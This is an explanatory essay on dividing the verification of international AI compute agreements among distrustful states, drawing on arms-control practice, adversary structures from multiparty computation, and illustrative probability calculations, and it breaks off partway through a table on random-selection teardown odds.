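# Dividing the Verification of AI Agreements Among Parties That Distrust Each Other

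## Background: hosts, inspectors and layers of verification

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. Arms-control treaties have relied on it for decades, and researchers now propose it for agreements that would limit artificial intelligence (AI). Such an agreement might cap the computing power used to train a model, or require a powerful model to pass agreed safety tests before its developer releases it widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust other states to do the same, since restraint by one side alone could leave that side weaker. One-sided restraint might not make the world safer either. If a certain kind of AI system would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction,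 a state gains little by holding back while its rival builds a careless version.

Checking an AI developer is difficult because inspectors would most like to see what the developer most wants to hide. A model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by running huge quantities of data through specialised chips. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the training data and code are also worth stealing. No government would let a rival's inspectors examine all of this freely. Baker and colleagues therefore look for verification methods that keep models, data and code confidential and still work against a state determined to conceal a violation.

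These two demands conflict. A device that collects enough information to catch cheating may also collect enough to spy, so the inspected state wants to control it. But a state that controls the device can make it report whatever the state likes. And if a single state designs, builds and runs every check, its government can defeat them all with one decision. One remedy is to assign different checks, or different jobs within a single check, to parties that distrust each other.

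### Who checks whom, and what

The *host* is the party whose site, chips or data are under inspection. The *inspector* is the party that needs convincing. Writers on nuclear arms control often call the inspector the monitor, and some AI papers call the host the Prover and the inspector the Verifier. In a reciprocal agreement, each state is a host at home and an inspector abroad, so it must also grant any intrusive right it demands. A *third party* is anyone else with a job in the scheme, such as a neutral state, an international body or a company in a country outside the dispute.

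Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale work, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months, and distinguish what the host would have to prove about declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, the inspector needs evidence that the host produced its models and outputs in the way it claims, and that those models have the required properties, such as having passed a given test. For undeclared computing, the inspector needs evidence that none is happening in known data centres and that no hidden data centres exist. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims an inspector might check, such as that a set of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones, or that training follows an agreed body of code and data. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification tools, so it has a commercial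 interest in verification.

Much of what follows concerns sites that both sides know about, but sharing out the cameras in a declared data centre does not help rivals find an undeclared one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that finding hidden chips is the first verification task to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. It cites Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Satellites reliably pick out sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

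### Six layers

A *verification layer* is a set of mechanisms that could check compliance from end to end on its own. A *layer holder* is the party that controls a layer or a decisive job within it. Baker and colleagues list six layers. The first is built into the chips, the next two are separate devices attached to the chips or placed near them, and the last three depend on people.

| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
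|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Functions inside the AI chip log traces of its activity for confidential analysis | The clearest view of what a chip does | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers that one side may not trust; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Technical and logistical difficulty; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
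| Analog sensors | Instruments such as power meters estimate total computing, while separate secured chips repeat part of the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff get a protected, narrow and non-public way to report violations | Simple, with precedents, nearly ready | Depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal they are |
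| Interviews of personnel | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, cyber operations and intercepted signals | Has precedents and may need nobody's permission | Adversarial, and hard for a third party to confirm |

The two middle technical layers are network taps and analog sensors. Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results over a network. A tap captures this traffic, and a small cluster of trusted chips can then recompute samples of the declared job to check whether the traffic matches. Analog sensors check the declared jobs from outside, using measurements such as power draw. If a hall's power draw implies 100 units of computing and the declared jobs account for 70, the host must explain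 the other 30. This check depends on an estimate of how efficiently the chips ran, which Baker and colleagues list among the open research problems.

They describe the six layers as "largely independent", meaning that a full version of each could verify compliance by itself, so several together can catch what one misses. This claim is about the mechanisms, and the parties that control them may not be independent. A chip feature and a network tap may fail for different technical reasons and still be controlled by the same ministry. The layers also differ in who would naturally control them. An intelligence service works for the inspecting state from the start, whereas a chip's security features are first controlled by the chip's designer.

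Most of this does not exist yet in usable form. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and they expect a determined state to get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They rate the layers based on people as closer to ready, though of unclear effectiveness. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, still describe the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and in need of testing. Pilots have begun, however. Amodo reports that it is building a system that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, though an agreement would cover thousands of chips. It also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan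 and publishes all the results, including failures.

### One camera, six jobs

One party seldom owns a whole layer. Someone has to design the equipment, manufacture it, operate it, hold its cryptographic keys, authenticate it and its data, and interpret the results. Each of these jobs is a *role*, and different parties can fill different roles.

A camera is a fair example, since Koopmanschap and Barten found tamper-proof cameras in five of the eight detailed proposals they compared. Suppose State A has promised to leave a hall of AI chips switched off, and a camera watches the only door to give State B evidence that nobody goes in to restart them.

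Engineers from States A and B design the camera together. If A designed it alone, the camera might contain a hidden mode that replays yesterday's pictures on command. If B did, it might contain a microphone. A factory in neutral State C then manufactures a batch from the drawings. The factory could still add an extra component, so someone must later compare a finished unit with the design. State A's technicians operate the camera because it stands on their territory and runs on their electricity. They can unplug it or cover the lens, but either would leave a visible gap in the record.

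The camera marks every picture using a secret key, and anybody who knows the key can make false pictures that pass as genuine. An international body could hold the key and load it in front of witnesses from both states. State B's specialists authenticate the pictures by testing the marks and examining the hardware. A panel with members from A, B and C interprets the pictures, deciding, for example, whether a person at the door at 3 a.m. is an electrician or evidence of a breach.

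Splitting the roles protects against frauds that require more than one of them. To send B a false picture of a closed door, A would need both the key and access to the cable, but A has only the cable and the international body has only the key. A panel that always concludes that it is seeing an electrician, however, can undo the honest work done in the other five roles, because that fraud requires only one role. Anyone dividing up a layer has to work out how many parties each possible fraud would require.

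### Certification, authentication and the tools behind them

*Certification* is the host's check. Before State A lets the camera into the building, its specialists check that the device is safe and sends out only the agreed pictures, with no secret radio transmissions or extra data hidden in the image files.

*Authentication* is the inspector's check, in which State B's specialists verify that the camera is the agreed model, that nobody has altered it, and that its pictures are true and untampered with. Both checks give specialists time alone with the device, when a dishonest one could alter it, so each side wants to handle it last.

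*Chain of custody* is unbroken, documented control of an object, so that no one can alter it unnoticed. For the camera, this could mean a crate with numbered seals, a log of every handover, and staff from both states travelling with it. If the camera spends even one night in a warehouse without explanation, the chain is broken, and the parties must authenticate the camera again or discard it.

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common formula, produces a 256-bit fingerprint. Even the slightest change to the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and finding two files with the same one would take about 2^128 attempts by any known method. A host can therefore hand over the hash of a model's weights today and show next year that the model under test is the same one, without revealing the weights.

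A *digital signature* uses two mathematically linked keys, a private one that makes signatures and a public one that checks them. The camera signs the hash of each picture with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key signed that exact picture. The signature is not evidence that the scene was real, because a camera pointed at a photograph of a closed door will also produce valid signatures.

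The cryptography behind such tools can become less secure over time. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Monitoring equipment meant to stay in place for ten years would need a signature scheme that the parties can replace. Each replacement changes the device's software, so certification and authentication would have to start again.

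### The position in December 2026

No government has publicly announced an AI agreement between rival states that includes verification, though calls for the means to verify one have multiplied. On 28 July 2026, according to Amodo, leading figures at all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development. In September, twenty nations called for a global oversight body, but the United States did not join them, according to Hallas (2026), *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*. That month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November,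 they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of the written statements released after the talks include that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump has also promised "joint guardrails" with Xi without saying what they would contain or when they would come, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former American security official cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks September's modest results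 may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Inside the United States, companies that signed a voluntary White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but auditors working for American companies give Beijing no way to check anything. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

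## What independence between parties means and what it is worth

If the American companies that signed the White House accord hired twelve different auditing firms between them, the Chinese government would have hardly more reason to believe the results than if they had all hired the same one. Every firm would depend on American fees and be subject to American law, so the US government could silence all twelve with one order.

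Two layer holders are *independent* of each other when no single decision, payment or threat can sway both. Two corrupt holders are still independent if someone had to corrupt each one separately. Independence also depends on who is applying the pressure. Two countries that rely on American troops for their defence may be independent of each other when China is the host, since a threat from Beijing to one need not affect the other. They are not independent when the United States is the host, because one change in American defence policy would put pressure on both.

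Baker and colleagues claim technical diversity for their six layers, but this means only that the equipment fails for different reasons. Plurality means only that there are several parties. A chip designer, a manufacturer, a cloud company and its customer are four separate businesses, and in ordinary commerce each has some reason to expose the others. Baker's group assumes that all four may collude against the inspector because one government coordinates them, so the inspector cannot take the usual short cuts, such as trusting the performance counters built into the chips. The group suggests running the same computation on devices from different suppliers to expose hidden functions, but this works only if those functions are "uncoordinated".

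Safety engineers study the mechanical version of this problem, which they call *common cause failure*. Several parts fail together for a shared reason, which can cancel the benefit of having spares. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to an American reactor safety study of 1975. Engineers look for whatever links the parts, such as a common design or the same maintenance crew. For layer holders, the links to look for are a common funder, supplier, legal system or military protector.

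### Two arrangements that look independent

Suppose three rival governments each send inspectors to watch the same data centre. No threat would sway all three governments, and each inspectorate has its own cameras, keys and analysts, but they all buy their cameras from one manufacturer. If someone at the factory adds a hidden mode that replays old pictures, and nobody finds it, the host can deceive all three inspectorates at once. Every layer of verification therefore depends on a manufacturer that the agreement doesn't mention.

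Real inspectorates share sources. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre passes its research results to both Euratom Safeguards, which inspects nuclear material in the European Union, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the worldwide nuclear inspectorate. Buying can be concentrated too. *Framework supply contract regarding the supply of NGSS equipment, software and service*, a tender notice on the procurement website Stotles, lists one firm as Euratom's supplier under a €4 million contract for monitoring equipment. None of this is evidence of tampering. One good laboratory is cheaper than two, so such dependencies tend to appear without anyone planning them.

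In the other arrangement, a university runs the power meters, an engineering firm runs the network taps, a foundation runs the whistleblower office, and a neutral state's ministry runs the cameras. The four use different equipment from different suppliers in different countries, so technical diversity is excellent. But the host pays all four. Without asking anyone to lie, it can let them know that next year's contracts are under review, and each will find its own reasons to treat an odd reading as a faulty sensor. They therefore fail the test of independence completely. They would come closer to passing if the host paid into a common fund some years ahead and could not withhold the money.

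### Listing the coalitions

A designer can apply the definition to a whole scheme by listing, for each layer, every set of parties that could together hide a violation from that layer. The designer then looks for the smallest set of parties that could hide a violation from every layer.

Suppose State A is the host and State B is the inspector, and neutral States C and D and an international body also take part. The camera from the previous section is one layer. The international body holds the camera's key, and a panel of A, B and C interprets the pictures by majority vote. A network tap is another layer. The international body holds its keys too, and C houses the trusted chips that recompute samples of the declared work. D runs a whistleblower office.

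| Layer | Smallest coalitions that can hide a violation |
|---|---|
| Camera | A and the body (forged pictures), or A and C (a panel majority) |
| Network tap | A and the body (forged records), or A and C (false recomputation) |
| Whistleblower office | A and D (buried reports) |

The smallest coalitions that can defeat all three layers are A with C and D, and A with the international body and D. A is in every coalition because it is the host, and B is in none as long as it wants violations found. If the parties simplified the scheme by giving the whistleblower office to the international body, A and that body could defeat all three layers by themselves.

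The parties can also make fraud harder without adding anyone. Suppose C takes over the camera's key and the body takes over the tap's recomputation. A would then need C for the camera, the body for the tap and D for the office, a coalition of four. Concentrating roles within each layer helps because, where any one role is enough for a fraud, each extra role holder gives A another party it could bribe.

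The size of a coalition on such a list matters only if its members are independent. If A pays D's budget, the two count as one party, and the coalition of four is really one of three. Each way of cheating also needs its own list. Baker's group points out that a host trying to avoid detection will pick the route where it is least likely to be caught, so a scheme is roughly as strong as its protection against that route. In the example, the camera and the tap watch only the declared site, so A could use a hidden data centre with D as its only accomplice. Separate lists also don't show when small violations along several routes add up to a large one.

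### Adversary structures

Cryptographers have worked out the general form of this list for *secure multiparty computation*, in which several parties jointly compute a result from private inputs. A protocol is secure if cheating parties learn no more than they would if everyone had handed their inputs to a trusted outsider. A review entry for Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer's *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* (2002) describes players who want to cooperate but do not trust each other and have no trusted party to turn to. Rival states are in much the same position.

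Early results set limits on the number of cheats a protocol can withstand. With *n* players and a secure channel between each pair, a protocol can withstand *t* cheats who only eavesdrop if and only if *t* is less than *n*/2. If the cheats may also lie, *t* must be less than *n*/3. Adding a reliable broadcast channel, on which everyone receives the same message, raises the limit for liars back to *n*/2, but with a tiny probability of error.

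Hirt and Maurer replaced the limit on the number of colluding players with a list of coalitions. Smith and Stiglic (2018), in *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures*, define an *adversary structure* as a collection of sets of players that contains every subset of each set in it. The collection holds the coalitions that a protocol can withstand, and a protocol that withstands a coalition also withstands any part of it. A limit of *t* colluding players is the special case in which the structure contains every set of at most *t* players. In verification, the coalitions that can defeat a scheme are the ones outside the structure.

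Listing which coalitions might collude takes more work than counting how many parties might, but it reflects political relationships better, because a state is more likely to collude with an ally than with a rival. Five parties can form only 32 sets, including the empty one.

A structure is Q² if no two of its coalitions together include every player, and Q³ if no three do. Hirt and Maurer showed that these conditions replace the *n*/2 and *n*/3 limits. On the camera panel, A might persuade C to overlook a breach, and B might persuade C to invent one. A panel meant to withstand both {A, C} and {B, C} fails the Q² condition, because those two coalitions together include all three members. If A and C report an electrician and B reports a breach, an outsider cannot tell whether A and C are hiding a breach or B is inventing one.

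Suppose the panel adds two more neutrals, D and E, and the designer fears that each rival might win over one neutral. Any two of these coalitions now leave out at least one member, so the structure is Q². But three can include everyone, as {A, C}, {B, D} and {A, E} do, so it is not Q³. The panel would therefore need the equivalent of a broadcast channel, such as open sessions in which no member can give different accounts to different colleagues.

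These theorems protect the computation, but like a digital signature they cannot make a false picture true.

### What separation is worth in numbers

Probabilities give a rough idea of how much independence matters. All the inputs here are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for AI verification.

Suppose there are three layers, and each misses a violation with probability 0.2 when its holder is honest. Each holder also has a probability of 0.1 of being corrupt, and a corrupt holder reports nothing. If one party holds all three layers, a violation goes unreported when that party is corrupt, or when it is honest and all three layers miss:

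0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.107, or 10.7%.

If three independent parties hold one layer each, each layer fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and all three fail together with probability 0.28³ ≈ 2.2%. This is about a fifth of the probability when one party holds all three layers, even though no instrument has improved.

If there is also a 5% chance that all the holders collude, perhaps because they would all like the violation to happen, the result is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.022 = 0.071, or 7.1%. A fourth independent holder with a fourth layer lowers this only to 5.6%, and even a hundred holders could not bring it below 5%. Past a certain point, the parties gain more by making collusion among all the holders less likely than by recruiting another holder.

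| Arrangement | Chance that a violation goes unreported |
|---|---|
| One party holds all three layers | 10.7% |
| Three independent holders | 2.2% |
| Three holders, two of whom answer to the same paymaster | 3.8% |
| Three holders with one supplier, which is corrupt with probability 0.1 | 12.0% |
| Four holders, all on the host's payroll, whom one threat moves with probability 0.1 | 10.1% |
| Three holders, with a 5% chance that all collude | 7.1% |
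| Four holders, with a 5% chance that all collude | 5.6% |

The shared supplier and the host's payroll remove nearly all the benefit of having several holders. But the comparison with a single party slightly understates the benefit of separation, because a pressure strong enough to sway three holders at once would presumably sway one too. With the same 5% added, the single party misses 15.2% of violations, compared with 7.1% for the three.

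Reliability engineers would recognise the 5% term as a *beta-factor model*. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a manual for reliability software, describes it as the most basic option, which covers parts failing singly and the whole group failing together but ignores every combination in between. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call it the de facto standard in safety engineering. It suits identical pumps better than governments, since two of three holders may well collude while the third stays honest. The alpha model, also in the PTC manual, instead assigns separate probabilities to exactly two failures, exactly three and so on. Bäckström, He and colleagues note that once failures share a cause, the chance that one part fails depends on the state of the others. So discovering that one layer holder was bribed should make everyone more suspicious of the rest.

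The calculation probably overstates the benefit of separation because it treats corruption as equally likely whether or not the host is planning a violation. A real host would be more likely to cheat after it had bribed the holders, so the share of actual violations that go unreported would be higher than these figures. But the host also risks exposure each time it approaches a holder. To bribe three, it must approach three, and any of them might report the offer to the rival's embassy.

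Layers also protect each other. An interviewee with experience of chip manufacturing told Baker's group that many people in the company would by default know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several sign-offs. Someone who sabotages the chip layer therefore creates witnesses who could report it through the whistleblower layer.

Little published work would help to replace the invented numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten state that their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rival governments that each choose whether to pause or advance an AI programme. Both prefer mutual restraint to a race, yet without monitoring each does better by advancing whatever the other does. The model treats monitoring as a single level of intensity that both governments pay for, so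 it does not account for who controls the equipment. It does set a limit on separation, since no state will spend more on verification than it gains from cooperating. It also suggests that 2.2% would be optimistic as a measure of deterrence, because a violation detected late hurts the violator less.

### How many alarms should count

All these figures depend on one honest alarm being enough to expose a violation. But a holder can also fabricate an alarm. A rival might want to halt the host's research, or a neutral party might be repaying a favour. Suppose each holder fabricates an alarm against an innocent host with probability 0.05. If the parties act on any single alarm, the probability of a false one from three independent holders is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. If the parties require two alarms out of three, this falls to 0.7%, but the scheme then misses 19.1% of violations, because a violation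 stays hidden if one holder keeps silent and another misses it by chance.

Those misses are nearly double the 10.7% missed by a single party holding everything. Parties that divide the layers and require a majority may catch fewer violations than if they had not divided them, but they gain protection against false accusation.

With *n* holders and a rule that requires *k* alarms, faking a violation takes *k* dishonest holders, and hiding one takes *n* − *k* + 1 silent holders. These numbers add up to *n* + 1, so if the number of holders is fixed, any rule change that makes faking harder makes hiding easier. Adding holders can improve protection against both. Five independent holders with a two-alarm rule would miss 2.4% of violations and raise false alarms 2.3% of the time, though each extra holder adds expense and takes time.

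The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how often the host cheats. If it cheats in one review period out of ten, only 43% of alarms are genuine under the any-alarm rule, compared with 93% under the two-of-three rule. If a government punished its rival after every alarm under the any-alarm rule, the rival would be innocent in more than half of those cases.

The alarms also need to be independent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has the United States and China each run their own verification effort, built on their intelligence services, alongside a joint technical body. If China violated the agreement, its own effort would not help expose the violation, leaving two sources of alarm. Baker's group notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies and not through its own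 work. If the joint body likewise raised an alarm because American intelligence had tipped it off, the two alarms would be one piece of evidence counted twice, and a rule requiring two alarms would offer no protection against a fabricated tip.

The parties can avoid part of the trade-off by separating the decision to investigate from the decision to punish. Suppose two alarms are enough to establish a violation, while a single alarm triggers a closer inspection by someone other than the holder who raised it. Suppose this inspection confirms 90% of real violations and 5% of fabricated ones.

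| Rule, leaving out general collusion | Missed violations | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| One party holds all three layers | 10.7% | 5.0% |
| Three holders, any alarm counts | 2.2% | 14.3% |
| Three holders, two alarms needed | 19.1% | 0.7% |
| Three holders, two alarms or one confirmed by inspection | 3.9% | 1.4% |

The last rule beats the single party on both counts, but this depends on inspectors arriving in time. If the host can remove evidence first, so that inspectors confirm only half of the real violations, the miss rate rises back to 10.7%.

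Baker's group proposes escalating responses to ambiguous evidence that would fit such a rule. The inspector first asks for clarification, ideally through a standing commission of experts from both sides, then moves to a focused investigation and then to more intrusive checks. In an emergency, it could demand that the host switch off some or all of its AI computing during the investigation. That would stop any violation on the declared chips, but it is expensive for the host, and a rival could abuse it if one invented alarm were enough to trigger it. A single alarm can therefore safely prompt a request for clarification, but a shutdown should require at least two alarms from holders who got their information from different sources.

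## Making one instrument that host and inspector both trust

An honest layer holder will still miss violations if someone has tampered with its instruments, and most of those instruments would be in the host's building. Nuclear weapons laboratories faced this problem long before anyone proposed AI treaties, because measuring a country's weapons plutonium can reveal how it builds its warheads.

Suppose Russia declares that a sealed canister holds plutonium from a dismantled weapon, and American inspectors want to check this with a radiation detector. Before the detector goes near the canister, Russian specialists will want to examine the detector alone, in case it contains a transmitter that would send the readings out of the building. The Americans will also want time alone with it, in case someone has altered it to approve a canister of scrap metal. Whichever side goes first must then hand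 the detector to the other. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) observe that both sides will typically want to be the last to have access, and propose a procedure that gives each side something close to that.

The inspector has to do any laboratory testing of the detector before it measures a secret object. Afterwards the detector may hold traces of the secret, so the inspector can no longer take it to a laboratory, as Tolk (2007) points out in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*.

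Testing the detector on known radioactive sources just before use is not enough either. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001), in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, warn of a *hidden switch*, software or hardware that changes the result when it receives a trigger, such as a radio signal. The host would leave the switch off during the tests and turn it on for the real measurement. They add that if the inspector has to take the host's word that the instrument is sound, it would be much cheaper to take the host's word about the canister instead.

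### What the information barrier lets through

An *information barrier* is the set of enclosures, software and procedures that keeps the raw measurement away from the inspector and lets out only an agreed result. Behind some barriers, the instrument tests the measurement against a threshold. If the two sides agreed on a threshold of, say, two kilograms of plutonium, a canister with three kilograms and one with five would both produce a green light, and the inspector would learn nothing about the difference. *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, lists other properties that a red or green light could indicate, such as the presence of nuclear material or the proportions of plutonium isotopes. The Trusted Radiation Identification System, which Padilla and Valencia describe in *Arms Control Verification Technologies*, instead compares an object's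 gamma-ray spectrum with spectra recorded earlier and reports only yes, no or failure.

*Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), a report by American laboratory experts, calls for a casing that keeps secrets in and remote-control signals out, so that nobody can operate a hidden switch by radio. The casing would not stop a switch that responds to the date or to the number of measurements so far. Tolk notes that a detector that reaches its answer quickly is probably measuring a strong source, so even a single light can leak information through its timing. The designers could prevent this by having the light come on after a fixed interval, whatever is in the canister.

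This protection makes the inspector's job harder. A green light is less persuasive than a spectrum that a physicist can study, and the inspector has to trust everything between the detector and the light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, object that information barriers make inspection systems much more complex, and so harder to certify and authenticate.

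One approach is to build instruments that reduce the need for an information barrier. Padilla and Valencia describe one from Sandia National Laboratories called CONFIDANTE. A detector sits at the centre of a cylindrical mask, and two objects that the host has declared identical stand on opposite sides. Every opening in the mask has a closed segment exactly opposite, so whenever the mask blocks part of one object, it exposes the matching part of the other. If the objects are identical, the count rate stays level apart from random noise. The device never records an image that anyone could steal. The inspector still needs to know that one of the two objects is a genuine warhead.

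A barrier around a network tap in an AI data centre could enclose the trusted chips and the comparison of recomputed samples with the traffic. The inspector would see only whether the samples matched.

### Who counts as the supplier

How much work it takes to certify and authenticate an instrument depends on who provides it. In the Sandia paper *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz defines the provider as the last party to have sole control of the equipment. If the host buys a detector from a catalogue and keeps it in a storeroom until the inspectors arrive, the detector is host-supplied, whoever made it.

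Having the host supply the instrument suits the most secret objects. Geelhood and colleagues wrote their guidelines for detectors that Russia was to build for Mayak, a Russian store for weapons plutonium. The United States would see only pass or fail lights, and its specialists would authenticate the detectors through documents, tests and private examination of randomly chosen parts. According to *FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017), a report from Sandia and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, the side that supplies the equipment starts with more confidence in it, and the other side has to gain the same confidence before anyone uses it.

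When inspectors supply the equipment, the burden of checking it falls on the host. The IAEA usually works this way, designing and authenticating its own instruments before the host certifies them. Inspectors also brought radiation detectors under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. An agreement of the treaty's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* let the host spend up to five days partly dismantling the detectors in the inspectors' presence, using only non-destructive methods. The inspectors could then confirm that the detectors still worked. The same teams used satellite receivers that the host provided, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol*. Padilla and Valencia say that detectors under such treaties have mostly been used to confirm that something was *not* a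 nuclear weapon, which probably made it easier for hosts to accept the other side's instruments.

Buying equipment off the shelf saves money, and buying it anonymously makes it hard for a rival to tamper with the right unit. Tolk recommends such *blind buys* for hardware, software, and the compilers that turn source code into machine code. He also suggests buying enough critical chips for the whole inspection regime, from a single production lot if practical, because identical chips are easier to inspect. But one bad lot would then compromise every instrument. A commercial processor can also do far more than the task requires, and both sides must be confident that it does nothing beyond the agreed work. For this reason Glaser (2018), in *Hardware Security at the Limit*, turns to vintage electronics, including a detector built around the 6502, a 1970s processor. The processor's designers never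 imagined its use in sensitive measurements, so they had little reason to plant a hidden switch. The detector stores secret data on punched cards.

Brotz mentions that host and inspector could also each supply some of the components and then assemble the device together before use. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron go further and have the two sides design the whole instrument together.

### Six steps from design to use

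| Step | What happens | Whom it reassures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint development | Host and inspector design the instrument, cooperate as far as possible on building and testing it, and each keep an identical reference copy, the "gold copy" | Both |
| 2. Host certification | The host examines several finished copies | Host |
| 3. Random selection | The inspector picks one copy for use and one or more to take home; the rest go into storage under joint seal | Inspector |
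| 4. Off-site teardown | The inspector takes its copies apart in its own laboratory | Inspector |
| 5. Joint functional testing | The two sides test the chosen copy in the host's building | Inspector |
| 6. Use | The chosen copy measures the declared object | Both, if the first five steps went well |

The host is therefore the last to inspect, in private, the copy that measures its secrets. The inspector never examines that copy alone, but it can spend months dismantling others that should be identical. Until the inspector chooses, nobody knows which copies will be used and which will be dismantled, so a host that tampers with one risks having it end up in the inspector's laboratory.

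The procedure fails if either side can insert a "black box", meaning any part the other side does not fully understand. The host could use one to hide a switch, and the inspector could use one to hide a transmitter. Either side can veto a design that includes one. The accompanying slides by MacArthur and colleagues extend the ban to secret keys, which is a problem for cameras that sign their pictures with a private key.

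The two sides otherwise want much the same features. Of the fourteen design principles that MacArthur, Hauck and Thron list, ten serve both, including simplicity, inspectable parts and complete documentation. Two matter mainly to the host, and require that the device not reveal secrets when it fails or retain them once it is switched off. The other two, protection from unauthorised access and features that reveal tampering, matter more to the inspector, because the host already controls its own building.

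Functional testing is less powerful here than elsewhere because the natural test objects are several kilograms of plutonium and belong to the host. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron doubt that anyone could put one of these inside the detector without the host knowing which one it was. A generator of artificial signals would avoid this problem but leave the detectors themselves untested.

### Comparing a device with its design

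Teardown is useful only if the inspector can recognise a doctored copy. Brotz proposes building this ability in stages, starting from a written list of everything the device should do. The agreement forbids any other function. For a circuit board, engineers turn the requirements into a circuit diagram, the diagram into a list of connections, and that list into a physical layout. At each stage, specialists compare the new output with the previous one to check that it does everything it should and nothing else. An output that passes becomes the reference for the next stage, and so on up to the working device.

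An *exact comparison* looks for any difference. If the inspector already has a trusted copy of the software in the same compiled form, it can compare that copy's hash with the hash of the software in the device. A mismatch need not mean fraud, because two compilers can turn the same source code into different machine code that does the same job.

A *functional comparison* determines what an output does and checks this against the reference. The two sides need it whenever one kind of document is converted into another, such as source code into machine code. It usually leaves some doubt, and in many cases researchers still have to build the tools. Once a functional comparison has established that the machine code is faithful to the source, later inspections can use the quick exact comparison.

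Brotz suggests testing each functional method on faithful outputs and on deliberately modified ones, and counting both kinds of mistake. These mistakes add up when an instrument needs several methods. If it needed all eight kinds of functional comparison that Brotz lists, and each correctly accepted faithful work 95% of the time (an illustrative figure), an untampered instrument would pass them all only 66% of the time. The inspector would then have a suspicion to pursue in about a third of honest cases. But a cheating host needs to get a modification past only the weakest comparison.

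Processors are likely to be the hardest part because they are the most complex, according to *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016). Kouzes and colleagues therefore suggest that designers might choose an older, simpler processor over a powerful one with unneeded features.

Teardown cannot find a flaw that is also in the gold copy. If one side slips a weakness into the agreed design, every instrument built from it will match the gold copy. Only careful work in the first step can prevent this.

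### The odds of random selection

Suppose the host presents *N* copies of the instrument and has secretly doctored *d* of them. The inspector picks one to use and then *k* others to tear down. The host succeeds if the copy in use is doctored and all *k* torn-down copies are clean.

The chance that the copy in use is doctored is *d*/*N*. That leaves *N* − 1 copies, of which *N* − *d* are clean. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the chance that all *k* teardown copies are clean is C(*N* − *d*, *k*)/C(*N* − 1, *k*). Cheating therefore succeeds with probability

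(*d*/*N*) × C(*N* − *d*, *k*)/C(*N* − 1, *k*).

With ten copies and three teardowns, the results are as follows.

| Doctored copies | Cheating succeeds | Teardown exposes the host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 70.8% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 91.7% |

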